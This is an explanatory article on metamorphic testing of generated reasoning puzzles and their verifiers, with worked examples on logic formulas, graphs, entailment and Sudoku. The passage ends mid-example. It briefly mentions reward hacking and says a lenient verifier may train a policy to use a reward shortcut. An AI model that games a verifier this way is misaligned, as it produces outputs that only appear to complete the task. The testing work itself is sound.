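# Metamorphic testing and consistency checks for generated reasoning tasks

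## Background: testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. A tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct answer follows from the problem itself, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either version. Software engineers devised the method in the 1990s for programs whose results are hard to check. It also suits the puzzles and exercises that programs now generate in bulk to train and test language models, where either the model's answer or the puzzle's official answer may be wrong.

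### From a seed to a reward

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of over 100 such tasks, ranging from algebra and logic to graph problems and games. One is a version of the old puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. Zoey and Riley live on an island where sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. Zoey says that Riley is a fool. Riley says that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool whose statement was true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool, and because Zoey's statement is false, Riley is a sage. Riley's statement is then true, as a sage's must be, so this is the one solution to the puzzle.

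A program called the generator produced this puzzle. It starts from a random seed (a number that fixes all its random choices, so that the same seed always yields the same puzzles) and from settings such as the number of islanders and the permitted depth of their statements. It first produces the puzzle as data. Person 0 accuses person 1 of lying, person 1 asserts that person 0 or person 1 tells the truth, and the solution is (false, true). This concrete problem is called an instance, and the stored solution is its reference answer. A separate step, the rendering, turns the data into the English given to a model, adding names and using "sage" and "fool" for the traditional "knight" and "knave". Another program, the verifier, then checks a proposed answer and returns a score. For some tasks, the verifier cannot simply look for a match with the reference answer. Rubik's Cube, for example, has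 many correct solutions, according to the project description on PyPI's *Reasoning Gym* page.

The score can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the policy, attempts an instance, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that scored well. In Hugging Face's *Reasoning Gym Environment*, a wrapper around the library, each exchange consists of one question, one submitted answer and one score. In their own training runs, Stojanovski and colleagues gave 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for proper formatting, so a properly formatted wrong answer still received some reward.

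The library's first design principle is that every task must be automatically checkable without human judgement, so no person reads the answers. The other two principles call for large spaces of possible solutions, which should make overfitting and reward hacking harder, and for parameters that control difficulty. Stylistic parameters, such as variable names and number formats, are meant to vary a problem's presentation without changing its difficulty. Comparing a model's answers across renamings is one way to test whether the difficulty stays the same for that model.

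### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is any way of knowing a test's correct output. When a model solves the island puzzle, the reference answer is the oracle. But a program generates the reference answer, and nothing in the set-up so far checks that the program is correct.

The usage example on PyPI uses seed 42 to generate ten questions about counting animals' legs, then asserts that the verifier gives each stored answer the full score of 1.0. One question asks for the total number of legs on a crab, two lobsters, a human, a cow and a bee, and the stored answer is 42. If the generator had counted eight legs for the crab instead of ten, the stored answer would be 40, the verifier would give it the full score, and the assertion would still pass. The check is useful for confirming that the generator and verifier agree, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

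Software testers call the lack of a usable oracle the test oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate it with a program that finds the shortest path through a network. It is easy to check that an edge joins each stop on the returned route to the next, but checking that no shorter route exists in a sizeable network more or less means solving the problem again.

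A sine function shows how to test a program without knowing the right answer. Suppose a program prints sines to a hundred significant figures, and a tester wants to check it at x = 1.234 but has no hundred-digit value to compare with. Since sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, the program should print the same number, up to rounding, for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. A program that mistakenly reads its input as degrees returns roughly 0.0215 for the first and 0.0333 for the second. These results differ, so the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing that the true value is about 0.9438.

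### Metamorphic relations

A rule like the one about sines is a metamorphic relation. In its simplest form it has an input part and an output part. Write *f* for the function that the program computes, $x_1$ for the source input and $x_2$ for the follow-up input made from it. The relation is then a conditional:

$$r_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

If the inputs satisfy the input relation, the outputs must satisfy the output relation. For the sine function, the input relation is $x_2 = \pi - x_1$ and the output relation is equality.

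Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more general definition in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. For a sequence of $n \ge 2$ inputs from a set *X*, with outputs in a set *Y*, a metamorphic relation is a subset $R \subset X^n \times Y^n$ that must always contain the inputs and outputs of a correct program. The conditional above is a special case in which *R* excludes only the combinations where the inputs are related in the stated way but the outputs are not. The first *k* inputs are called source inputs, the rest are follow-up inputs, and the whole sequence is a metamorphic group.

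The extra generality is useful because some relations need three or more runs, and some build the follow-up input from the source output. Chen and colleagues give an example that does both, again using the shortest-path program. The tester asks for the shortest route from *x* to *y*, picks any stop *v* on the returned route, then asks for the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y*. These two distances must add up to the distance from *x* to *y*.

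With reasoning tasks the source and follow-up inputs are whole instances. Take the island puzzle as the source instance. To make a follow-up instance, exchange the names Zoey and Riley wherever they occur, both in the list of inhabitants and in the two statements. Now Riley does the accusing, and Zoey says that Riley is a sage or Zoey is a sage. The logic has not changed, so whatever a solver concluded about Zoey it must now conclude about Riley, and the other way round. A pair of answers that breaks this rule is a violation. If each reply calls one islander a sage and the other a fool, there are four possible pairs:

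| Answer to the source instance | Answer to the follow-up instance | Relation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoey fool, Riley sage | Zoey sage, Riley fool | holds | both |
| Zoey fool, Riley sage | Zoey fool, Riley sage | violated | source only |
| Zoey sage, Riley fool | Zoey sage, Riley fool | violated | follow-up only |
| Zoey sage, Riley fool | Zoey fool, Riley sage | holds | neither |

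A tester can fill in the third column without seeing the last. The method works because, as the middle rows show, two identical replies here prove that one of them is wrong, although the replies don't show which. The bottom row shows the method's limits.

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness. Every correct program satisfies it, so a program that breaks it is incorrect somewhere. An incorrect program can also satisfy it, and not only in contrived cases. A program that returns 2 sin(x) passes the sine test at every x. In the island puzzle, a solver that reverses every verdict of a perfect solver, sage for fool and fool for sage, gets every instance wrong. Reversing verdicts and exchanging names give the same result in either order, so this solver passes every name-exchange test that the perfect solver passes, and more tests with the same relation will not expose it.

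Other relations may catch the error, so the choice of relation matters. The generator that gives crabs eight legs would pass a test that doubles the number of every animal and expects twice as many legs. It would fail a test that replaces a crab with a lobster and expects the same total. But to write that test, the tester has to know that crabs and lobsters have the same number of legs, which is part of the knowledge the missing oracle would have supplied. Zheng and colleagues report the same weakness in attempts to catch language models stating falsehoods. A model that repeats the same false claim however the question is worded passes a consistency check.

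### Origin and present extent

Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in a technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They observed that testers studied the tests that revealed errors but usually did nothing more with the ones that passed, and argued that passed tests could be used to create new ones. One example is a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, but has an error in one line that makes it skip an element whenever it moves into the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program reports both as missing.

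Anyone can check the first output in this example by looking at position 6 of the list. The technique is useful even when an oracle exists for the single output, because a faulty program can still produce a correct output. The report acknowledges that choosing good follow-up tests takes knowledge of the domain and of the mistakes programmers often make there. It presents the method as an addition to other ways of selecting tests and gives no general recipe for finding relations.

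Researchers began applying metamorphic testing to language models much later. Zheng and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of April 2026 and found 93 studies that combine the two. In 70 of them, researchers test the model. In 34, a model helps with the testing, for instance by proposing relations, and some studies do both. Few studies were published before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the number grew quickly after 2024. The survey groups the applications into false factual claims, fairness, robustness, code, and agents and dialogue, with no separate category for generated reasoning puzzles.

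The count probably understates the relevant work. The database search required a term such as "metamorphic testing" or "metamorphic relation" in a study's title, abstract or keywords, but much of the research that compares a model's answers before and after a rewording is called consistency or robustness testing instead. Such studies could enter the survey only by other routes, such as the citation trails that added 17 of the 93. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for metamorphic testing of language models, still calls the area underexplored. That is hard to reconcile with the number of papers in the survey, but it is more plausible if it refers to coverage, since the tool implements 36 of the 191 relations that its developers had collected.

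Three other methods have names or purposes similar to those of metamorphic testing. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. That property may concern a single output, whereas a metamorphic relation always involves several runs. Mutation testing adds faults to a program to check whether the existing tests detect them, so it alters the program, while metamorphic testing alters the input. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and compares their outputs.

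### Two things a violation can mean

When the program under test is a generator or a verifier, a violation means the task has a bug. If a tester exchanges the names in the island puzzle, runs the generator's own solving code on the new instance, and gets a reference answer that does not match the old one with the names exchanged, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Similarly, the verifier should give the renamed answer to the renamed instance the same score as the original answer to the original instance. These programs normally behave identically on every run once the seed is fixed, so a single violation is enough to show a bug, provided the relation holds for the task. Such bugs can also affect other projects that use the code. The package page for *reasoning gym* lists outside projects that build on the library, including NVIDIA's ProRL and PrimeIntellect's SYNTHETIC-2. Under RLVR,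 a lenient verifier may train the policy to use a reward shortcut, an output that the verifier accepts although it does not do what the task asks.

When a language model is under test, a violation is evidence about how the model answers. The tester usually has the reference answer and could simply count correct replies, but comparing replies also shows whether the model still answers correctly after an irrelevant change to the problem. A model that solves the puzzle about Zoey and Riley but fails when their names are swapped may have relied more on the wording, or on a memory of something similar, than on the logic.

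A model may also violate a relation by chance. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and Zheng and colleagues note that hardware and implementation details can make replies differ between runs even when the model always chooses the most probable next word. A violation can therefore be the same variation that would come from asking the original question twice. Zheng and colleagues recommend running each metamorphic group repeatedly and testing violations for statistical significance. They note that existing studies often rely on one or a few runs.

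## Transformations and the answers they imply

To judge whether two replies break a metamorphic relation, a tester has to know how changing the instance affects the correct answer. This depends on the question as well as the change. Swapping Zoey and Riley in the island puzzle also swaps the verdicts on them, but if the puzzle had asked how many islanders are fools, the answer would still be one. Some changes only limit what the new answer can be. For example, adding a road may shorten the quickest route between two towns but can't lengthen it.

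### Invariant, equivariant and ordered relations

Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to an instance $x$, and let $T$ be a transformation that turns $x$ into a follow-up instance $Tx$. An invariant relation requires the answer to stay the same:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

Swapping the islanders' names does not change the number of fools, because the swap turns every consistent set of verdicts into another with the same number of fools.

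Tests of models that read code mostly use invariant relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies. Testers usually rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing a *for* loop with an equivalent *while* loop, and check that the model's prediction stays the same. The review also mentions a test of type inference that changes whole numbers in the code. This changes what the program computes, but a variable that held a whole number still holds one, so the correct type is unchanged.

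An equivariant relation requires the answer to change in step with the instance:

$$f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

The answer map $T'$ changes the answer to match the change $T$ makes to the instance. If $T$ swaps two names in the island puzzle, $T'$ swaps them in the verdicts. The relation holds because a set of verdicts fits the original statements exactly when the renamed verdicts fit the renamed statements. In the special case of an invariant relation, $T'$ leaves every answer unchanged.

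A tester can apply the answer map to the source reply or apply its inverse to the follow-up reply. Aditi (2026) took the second approach in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. The models read hardware code and wrote assertions, which are formal statements of what the circuit must do. One transformation renamed the identifiers, so that `valid && ready` became `id_000 && id_001`. Aditi translated the names in the model's reply back before scoring it against the original reference answer. Because the same condition can be written in different ways, such as `a && b` and `b && a`, the scorer compared truth tables instead of text.

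An ordered relation fixes only the direction in which the answer may move:

$$f(Tx) \le f(x) \quad\text{or}\quad f(Tx) \ge f(x)$$

If $f$ is the length of the shortest route and $T$ adds a road, the first inequality holds, because every old route is still open.

*Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) combines an invariant relation with an ordered one. It tests SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula about numbers or other data can be true, by rewriting formulas with rules that preserve their meaning and should make them simpler. The solver must return the same verdict because the meaning hasn't changed, and it should take about as long as before or less. The timing is only an expectation, so a slower run on the simpler formula suggests a performance problem but doesn't prove that any answer is wrong.

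All these equations assume that each instance has one correct answer. If it has several, a perfect solver may return one of them for the source instance and an unrelated one for the follow-up. The relation then applies to the whole set of correct answers:

$$\text{Sol}(Tx) = T'\,\text{Sol}(x)$$

An answer $a$ is correct for $x$ exactly when $T'a$ is correct for $Tx$. For these tasks, the tester should check each reply with the verifier instead of requiring the replies to match.

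### Logical formulas

Many logic tasks give a formula and ask whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true, that is, whether the formula is satisfiable. Such formulas often come in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must hold, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a CNF formula with three clauses:

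$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

If $x_1$ is true, the last clause forces $x_3$ to be false, and the middle clause then forces $x_2$ to be true. If $x_1$ is false, the first clause forces $x_2$ to be false, and the middle clause then forces $x_3$ to be true. Both assignments satisfy all three clauses, so the formula has exactly two solutions, 110 and 001, written in the order $x_1x_2x_3$ with 1 for true and 0 for false.

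Now rename $x_1$ to $x_3$, $x_2$ to $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $x_2$, all at once:

$$(x_3 \lor \lnot x_1) \land (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_2)$$

Each value moves with its variable. The new $x_3$ takes the old value of $x_1$, the new $x_1$ takes the old value of $x_2$, and the new $x_2$ takes the old value of $x_3$. So 110 becomes 101, and 001 becomes 010. Both satisfy the new formula:

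| Old solution | Mapped solution | $x_3 \lor \lnot x_1$ | $x_1 \lor x_2$ | $\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 101 | holds, $x_3 = 1$ | holds, $x_1 = 1$ | holds, $x_2 = 0$ |
| 001 | 010 | holds, $x_1 = 0$ | holds, $x_2 = 1$ | holds, $x_3 = 0$ |

The new formula has no further solutions, since undoing the renaming would turn any such solution into a third solution of the original. The same argument works for every formula, because a renamed literal keeps its truth value and so each clause does too. The solutions are therefore equivariant under renaming, while their number and whether any exist are invariant. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025), which describes a neural network for satisfiability problems, states as a proposition that rearranging the clauses, the variables or both does not change satisfiability.

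A tester can easily move the values in the wrong direction. If the new $x_1$ took the old value of $x_3$, the new $x_2$ that of $x_1$, and the new $x_3$ that of $x_2$, then 110 would become 011, which violates the last clause. This mistake shows up with a cycle of three variables, as here, but not with a swap of two, because a swap is its own inverse.

Three other changes to a CNF formula are useful:

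- **Reordering.** Shuffling the clauses, or the literals inside a clause, leaves every solution as it was, because "and" and "or" do not depend on order.
- **Polarity flips.** Replacing $x_2$ by $\lnot x_2$ throughout the original formula gives $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$. The answer map reverses the value of $x_2$, so the solutions become 100 and 011. A reversed literal with a reversed value is as true as it was before.
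- **Added clauses.** The number of solutions can't rise, because every solution of the longer formula also satisfies the shorter one. Adding the one-literal clause $(x_1)$ to the original formula removes 001 and leaves 110. Adding $(x_3)$ as well leaves nothing. A satisfiable formula may become unsatisfiable in this way, but never the reverse.

Adding a clause that already follows from the others removes no solutions, so the relation is invariant in this case. For example, $(x_1 \lor x_3)$ already follows because the first clause requires $x_1$ if $x_2$ is true, and the middle clause requires $x_3$ if $x_2$ is false.

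Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, illustrate renaming, clause reordering and flips on a formula with the clauses $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$, $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)$ and $(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$. Its only solution makes both variables false. Swapping the two variables doesn't change that solution, so a tester who forgot to apply the answer map would see no violation. Their last version also includes a flip, which changes the solution to $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true, so the same mistake would produce a violation.

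*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) lists four kinds of change that preserve an SMT formula's meaning: reordering the assertions, reordering the operands of operators such as addition, reordering and renaming the symbols, and replacing operators such as "less than" with their mirror images, so that $a < b$ becomes $b > a$. The assertion $x + y < x \cdot z$ has four versions under operand reordering, because the sum and the product each have two orders. The paper defines a renaming as an injective function, so no two symbols get the same new name. Because the paper declares symbols in alphabetical order, renaming them can also change the order of their declarations.

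### Graphs

The same change to a graph can leave the answer to one question unchanged and alter the answer to another. For example, four towns could be joined by the roads A–B (length 2), B–D (5), A–C (4) and C–D (1). The shortest route from A to D is A–C–D, with length 5, while the route through B has length 7.

| Change | What follows for the route from A to D | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels B and C | Route becomes A–B–D, length stays 5 | Every route keeps its roads under new names |
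| List the roads in another order | Route and length stay the same | The order of the list says nothing about the roads |
| Multiply every length by 10 | Route stays the same, length becomes 50 | Every route becomes ten times as long, so their ranking is unchanged |
| Add a road B–C of length 1 | Length is at most 5 | Every old route is still open |

The route is equivariant under relabelling, meaning its labels change in the same way, and its length is invariant. Scaling by a positive factor leaves the route unchanged and multiplies its length by that factor.

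The added road gives a weaker test than the others. Its true effect is to create the route A–B–C–D with length 4, but a program that reports 5, or even 0, also satisfies the inequality. A tester can get an exact relation from a few more runs. Write $d$ for the shortest distances before the change. If the roads run both ways and have no negative lengths, adding a road of length $w$ between $u$ and $v$ gives a new distance from $s$ to $t$ of

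$$d'(s,t) = \min\{\,d(s,t),\; d(s,u) + w + d(v,t),\; d(s,v) + w + d(u,t)\,\}$$

since a shortest route need use the new road only once, in one direction or the other. In the example the three values are 5, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 1 + 5 = 10, so the new distance has to be 4.

The direction of an ordered relation depends on the question. Adding an edge to a graph can't increase the number of separate pieces, because nodes that had a path between them still have one. The extra edge also can't reduce the number of colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours, because any colouring that works with it also works without it.

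### Entailment questions

An entailment question gives premises and a conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, use three labels. The label is True if the premises $\Gamma$ entail the conclusion $q$ ($\Gamma \models q$), meaning that $q$ holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. It is False if $\Gamma \models \lnot q$, and Unknown otherwise.

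One of their examples has the premises that all social media applications have chat features or video features, and that TikTok is a social media application. The conclusion that TikTok has chat features or video features follows from these premises, so the label is True. Reordering the premises, repeating one, merging two into one sentence with "and", or splitting such a sentence can't change the label, because the premises are still all true in the same situations.

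Consistent renaming preserves the label too. If a situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, the same situation described in the new names makes the renamed premises true and the renamed conclusion false. Zhou and colleagues use a fresh symbol for each replacement, so two different properties can't merge into one.

A tester can also rewrite a single sentence into an equivalent one. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is true in exactly the same situations. Adding "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion about TikTok doesn't change whether it is true either, because a false alternative cannot make an "or" statement true. Under all twenty relations in the *LGMT* study, the label should stay the same.

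The answer map for negating the conclusion, which is not among those twenty transformations, follows from the definitions of the labels. True becomes False, False becomes True, and Unknown stays Unknown. The condition for labeling $q$ False, $\Gamma \models \lnot q$, is also the condition for labeling $\lnot q$ True. Because $\lnot\lnot q$ is equivalent to $q$, $\lnot q$ is False exactly when $q$ is True. A model that tends to output True regardless of the input can pass many invariant tests, but it fails this one whenever it outputs True for both versions.

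This answer map works only if the premises are consistent. Contradictory premises entail both $q$ and $\lnot q$, so the conclusion would be both True and False under the definitions. Zhou and colleagues removed questions with contradictory premises from LogicNLI, one of the three collections they used.

Adding a premise gives an ordered relation, though the labels are not ordered like numbers. As long as the premises remain consistent, Unknown can become True or False, but True and False cannot change, because whatever followed from the old premises still follows from the longer list. For example, "TikTok has chat features" is Unknown from the TikTok premises alone, but becomes True when the premise that TikTok has no video features is added. To guarantee that an Unknown label also stays the same, the tester has to establish separately that the new premise is irrelevant to the conclusion.

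### Grids

A Sudoku puzzle is a partly filled 9×9 grid that the solver must complete so that every row, every column and every 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The digits are only labels, so a tester can permute them freely. The three rows that run through the same boxes form a band, and the tester can only reorder rows within a band or reorder whole bands. The same goes for columns, where the groups of three are called stacks. The tester can also reflect the grid in its main diagonal, which turns rows into columns.

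All these operations send rows and columns to rows or columns, send boxes to boxes, and keep different digits different, so a valid completed grid stays valid. The answer map applies the same operation to the completed grid. If the original puzzle has exactly one solution, so does the transformed puzzle, because undoing the operation would turn a second solution of the new puzzle into a second solution of the original. The number of given digits also stays the same.

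A quarter turn can be built from the other operations. Reflecting the grid in its main diagonal and then reversing the order of the columns turns it 90 degrees clockwise, and the columns can be reversed by reordering the stacks and the columns within each stack.

For mazes, the answer map depends on how the solver reports the path. Rotating a maze a quarter turn clockwise leaves the length of the shortest path unchanged, because each step still moves one square. If the solver lists the squares on the path, their coordinates must be rotated too. If it lists moves, "up" becomes "right", "right" becomes "down", "down" becomes "left", and "left" becomes "up".

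### Combining and undoing transformations

A tester doesn't need a new proof for every combination of these changes. Suppose that $T$ has the answer map $T'$ and $S$ has the answer map $S'$, for every instance to which they apply. Applying $T$ and then $S$ gives

$$f(STx) = S'f(Tx) = S'T'f(x)$$

so the tester applies the answer maps in the same order as the transformations. If $T$ has an inverse, write $y = T^{-1}x$. Then $f(x) = f(Ty) = T'f(y)$, and undoing the answer map gives

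$$f(T^{-1}x) = (T')^{-1}f(x)$$

The order of the transformations matters. Renaming the variables as before turns the worked formula's solution 110 into 101, and then flipping $x_2$ gives 111. Flipping $x_2$ first gives 100, and then renaming gives 001. Each result solves the formula made by the same two steps in the same order, but the two formulas are different. To get back to 110, the tester has to undo the last step first.

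Ordered relations can be combined only when they limit the answer in the same direction. Adding two roads can't lengthen the shortest route, but adding one road and closing another can lengthen it, shorten it or leave it unchanged, so that combination provides no test.

The safest way to program a transformation is to have one function return both the new instance and its answer map, so that both use the same random choices. The following pseudocode does this for CNF formulas, with the literal $x_3$ written as 3 and $\lnot x_3$ as −3.

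```
function transform_cnf(clauses, n, seed):
    rng  = random_generator(seed)
    pi   = random permutation of 1..n from rng     # old variable v becomes pi[v]
    flip = n random bits from rng                  # flip[v] = 1 reverses old variable v

    new_clauses = []
    for clause in clauses:
        new_clause = []
        for literal in clause:
            v    = abs(literal)
            sign = +1 if literal > 0 else -1
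            if flip[v] == 1:
                sign = -sign
            append sign * pi[v] to new_clause
        shuffle new_clause using rng
        append new_clause to new_clauses
    shuffle new_clauses using rng

    function map_answer(a):                        # source answer -> follow-up answer
        if a is "unsatisfiable": return a
        for v in 1..n:
            b[pi[v]] = a[v] XOR flip[v]
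        return b

    function unmap_answer(b):                      # follow-up answer -> source answer
        if b is "unsatisfiable": return b
        for v in 1..n:
            a[v] = b[pi[v]] XOR flip[v]
        return a

    return new_clauses, map_answer, unmap_answer
```

With `pi = [3, 1, 2]` and no flips, the function performs the renaming in the worked example, apart from the shuffling. Two quick checks catch most mistakes in such code. `unmap_answer(map_answer(a))` must return `a`, and the mapped answer must satisfy the new clauses whenever `a` satisfies the old ones.

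Biere and Heule made the amount of reordering adjustable because they wanted to disturb a formula slightly without destroying the structure in its original order. Their program gives the item at position $i$ of $n$ the score $i + w \cdot n \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and sorts the items by score. At $w = 0$ the order is unchanged. With 1,000 variables and $w = 0.01$, two variables can swap order only if they started fewer than ten places apart. The answer map is exact for every $w$, so the tester can vary how different the two instances look without weakening the relation.

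### Counting the variants

Renamings, reorderings and flips form a group, meaning that doing nothing counts as one of the operations, every operation has an inverse, and doing any two in succession is also one of the operations. The orbit of an instance is the set of all instances that the group can turn it into. Adding clauses or roads doesn't give a group, because no addition can undo another.

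An orbit can be smaller than the group, since some operations may leave the instance exactly as it was. These are its symmetries. Two operations produce the same variant exactly when one equals a symmetry followed by the other, so each variant arises from as many operations as there are symmetries:

$$\text{number of variants} = \frac{\text{number of operations}}{\text{number of symmetries}}$$

A graph with $n$ nodes has $n!$ relabellings, and the number of distinct labelled versions is $n!$ divided by the graph's number of symmetries. Four nodes joined in a ring have 4! = 24 relabellings. Four rotations and four reflections preserve the ring, so only 24/8 = 3 versions are distinct. If the question also asks for a path between two opposite nodes, the count must use the symmetries of the whole instance, including the question. Only two symmetries keep both of those nodes in place, so the number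 of distinct versions rises to 24/2 = 12.

These are versions of the data, and each can be written as text in many ways. A generator can list the ring's four edges in 4! = 24 orders and write each edge in two directions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The three labelled rings alone therefore have 3 × 24 × 16 = 1,152 possible edge lists.

The worked formula shows how extra operations can bring extra symmetries. Its three variables can be renamed in 3! = 6 ways, each giving a different set of clauses. Allowing polarity flips multiplies the number of operations by $2^3$, to 48, but these produce only 48/6 = 8 different sets of clauses, because six of the operations, counting the one that does nothing, leave the set unchanged. One of the six replaces $x_1$ by $\lnot x_3$, $x_2$ by $x_1$ and $x_3$ by $\lnot x_2$, which only reorders the three clauses.

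For Sudoku the operations multiply as follows:

- The nine digits have 9! = 362,880 orders.
- The rows have 3! orders within each of three bands, and the bands themselves have 3! orders, which makes $6^4$ = 1,296.
- The columns have another 1,296 arrangements.
- Reflecting the grid in the diagonal, or not, gives a factor of 2.

$$362{,}880 \times 1{,}296^2 \times 2 = 1{,}218{,}998{,}108{,}160$$

*The Structure of Reduced Sudoku Grids and the Sudoku Symmetry Group* (Jones, Perkins and Roach, 2012) gives a general formula that yields half this number for the 9×9 grid because it omits the reflection. The omission makes sense for grids with oblong boxes, where a reflection would turn a 2×3 box into a 3×2 one, but the count for grids with square boxes should include it.

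Few completed grids have any symmetry other than the trivial one, which changes nothing. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) reports that the largest number of symmetries is 648, and that only one grid has that many if equivalent grids are counted as one. That grid has the fewest variants, 1,218,998,108,160/648 = 1,881,169,920. The same minimum applies to unfinished puzzles with a single solution. An operation that preserves the given digits must turn the solution into a solution of the same puzzle, which can only be the solution itself, so every symmetry of the puzzle is also a symmetry of its solution.

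Small puzzles have far fewer distinct variants. A 4×4 Sudoku with 2×2 boxes has 3,072 operations by the same calculation, but Jones and colleagues count only 288 completed grids of that size, so at least eleven operations must leave any given grid unchanged. A tester who draws 100 random operations for such a grid can expect repeated variants and should remove them before counting tests. Each variant arises from the same number of operations, so drawing operations uniformly at random makes every variant equally likely.

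## When a transformation changes the problem after all

A metamorphic test can report a violation when the solver made no mistake. Either the transformation changed the correct answer in a way the tester didn't foresee, or the tester compared the two answers too strictly. A language model that solved both versions of a puzzle correctly then looks inconsistent, or a developer searches for a generator bug that doesn't exist.

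### Ties and multiple answers

The previous section's formula, $(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$, has the solutions 110 and 001. To get a single reference answer, a task might ask for the lexicographically first solution, meaning the first in dictionary order with 0 before 1. That is 001. Now flip the polarity of $x_1$:

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

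The answer map flips the first digit, so 001 becomes 101 and 110 becomes 010. Both results solve the new formula, but the first in dictionary order is now 010, the image of 110. A perfect solver therefore answers 001 for the original formula and 010 for the new one, while the tester expects 101 and reports a violation. Of the 48 combinations of renamings and flips for three variables, 24 produce the same false alarm on this formula.

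The simplest remedy is to drop the tie-breaking rule and accept any satisfying assignment. If the task needs a single answer, the tester can keep only instances with one solution, or transform the rule along with the formula. To transform the rule, the tester would ask in the follow-up question for the first solution in an order that puts $x_1 = 1$ before $x_1 = 0$. That gives 101, but the question is clumsier. Shuffling the clauses is safe even with the original rule, because it changes neither the solutions nor their order.

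Dropping the rule isn't enough if the tester still compares answers as strings. Suppose roads of equal length join A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and the question asks for a shortest route from A to C. Both A–B–C and A–D–C are correct. Swapping the labels B and D leaves the roads and the question unchanged ($Tx = x$), so a program that always gives the same answer to the same question returns the same route both times. But the answer map $T'$ turns each correct route into the other, so such a program fails the test whenever it answers correctly. Comparing the verifier's scores avoids this false alarm because the verifier accepts either route.

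Planning tasks need this treatment because many plans can reach the same goal. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small language model to write plans for problems in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. They scored each plan with VAL, a program that checks whether each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and whether the plan reaches the goal. A plan can therefore be valid without matching the reference plan.

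A verifier may also reject an answer for reasons other than its logic. Aditi's truth-table scorer for hardware assertions handles up to 16 basic conditions (65,536 rows) and treats `a == b` and `!(a != b)` as the same. But the prompt asks for one assertion per assignment, and the scorer rejects a reply that combines several assignments into one assertion, even if that assertion is logically compatible with the reference. If a model combines assignments in only one of the two versions, the violation comes from a failure to follow the output format. Recording the reason for each rejection separates these cases from logical errors.

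### Relations that hold only sometimes

Multiplying every road length by ten leaves the shortest route unchanged, but adding 2 to every length can change it. Suppose one route from *s* to *t* is a single road of length 5, and another has three roads of length 1, for a total of 3. After the addition, the direct road has length 7 and the other route has length 9, so the direct road is now the shortest route.

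Adding *c* to the length of every road turns a route of length *L* with *k* roads into one of length $L + kc$, so routes with more roads grow by more. Here the two routes tie at *c* = 1, and the direct road is shorter only for larger values. A tester would miss the problem by trying only *c* = 0.5, or by using the four-town map from the previous section, where both routes from A to D have two roads and so keep their ranking for any *c*.

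One remedy is to multiply instead of adding. Another is to keep the addition but ask for a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of roads that connects all the towns with the lowest total weight. With *n* towns, every spanning tree has exactly *n* − 1 roads, so adding *c* to the weight of every road adds $(n-1)c$ to the total for every tree and doesn't change which tree has the lowest total.

Reordering the parts of a condition also needs a restriction. In `a || b && c`, the "and" binds more tightly than the "or", so swapping `a` and `b` gives a different condition, `b || a && c`. If `a` is true and the others are false, the original is true and the new one is false. Aditi reordered only conditions whose parts were all joined by "and" or all by "or", and 38 of the 40 programs had at least one such condition.

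### Renaming that goes wrong

The previous section renamed $x_1$ to $x_3$, $x_2$ to $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $x_2$, all at once. If a program makes these replacements one after another in the text, it changes $x_1$ to $x_3$, and the last replacement then picks up the new $x_3$ together with the old one. The result is

$$(x_2 \lor \lnot x_1) \land (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_2)$$

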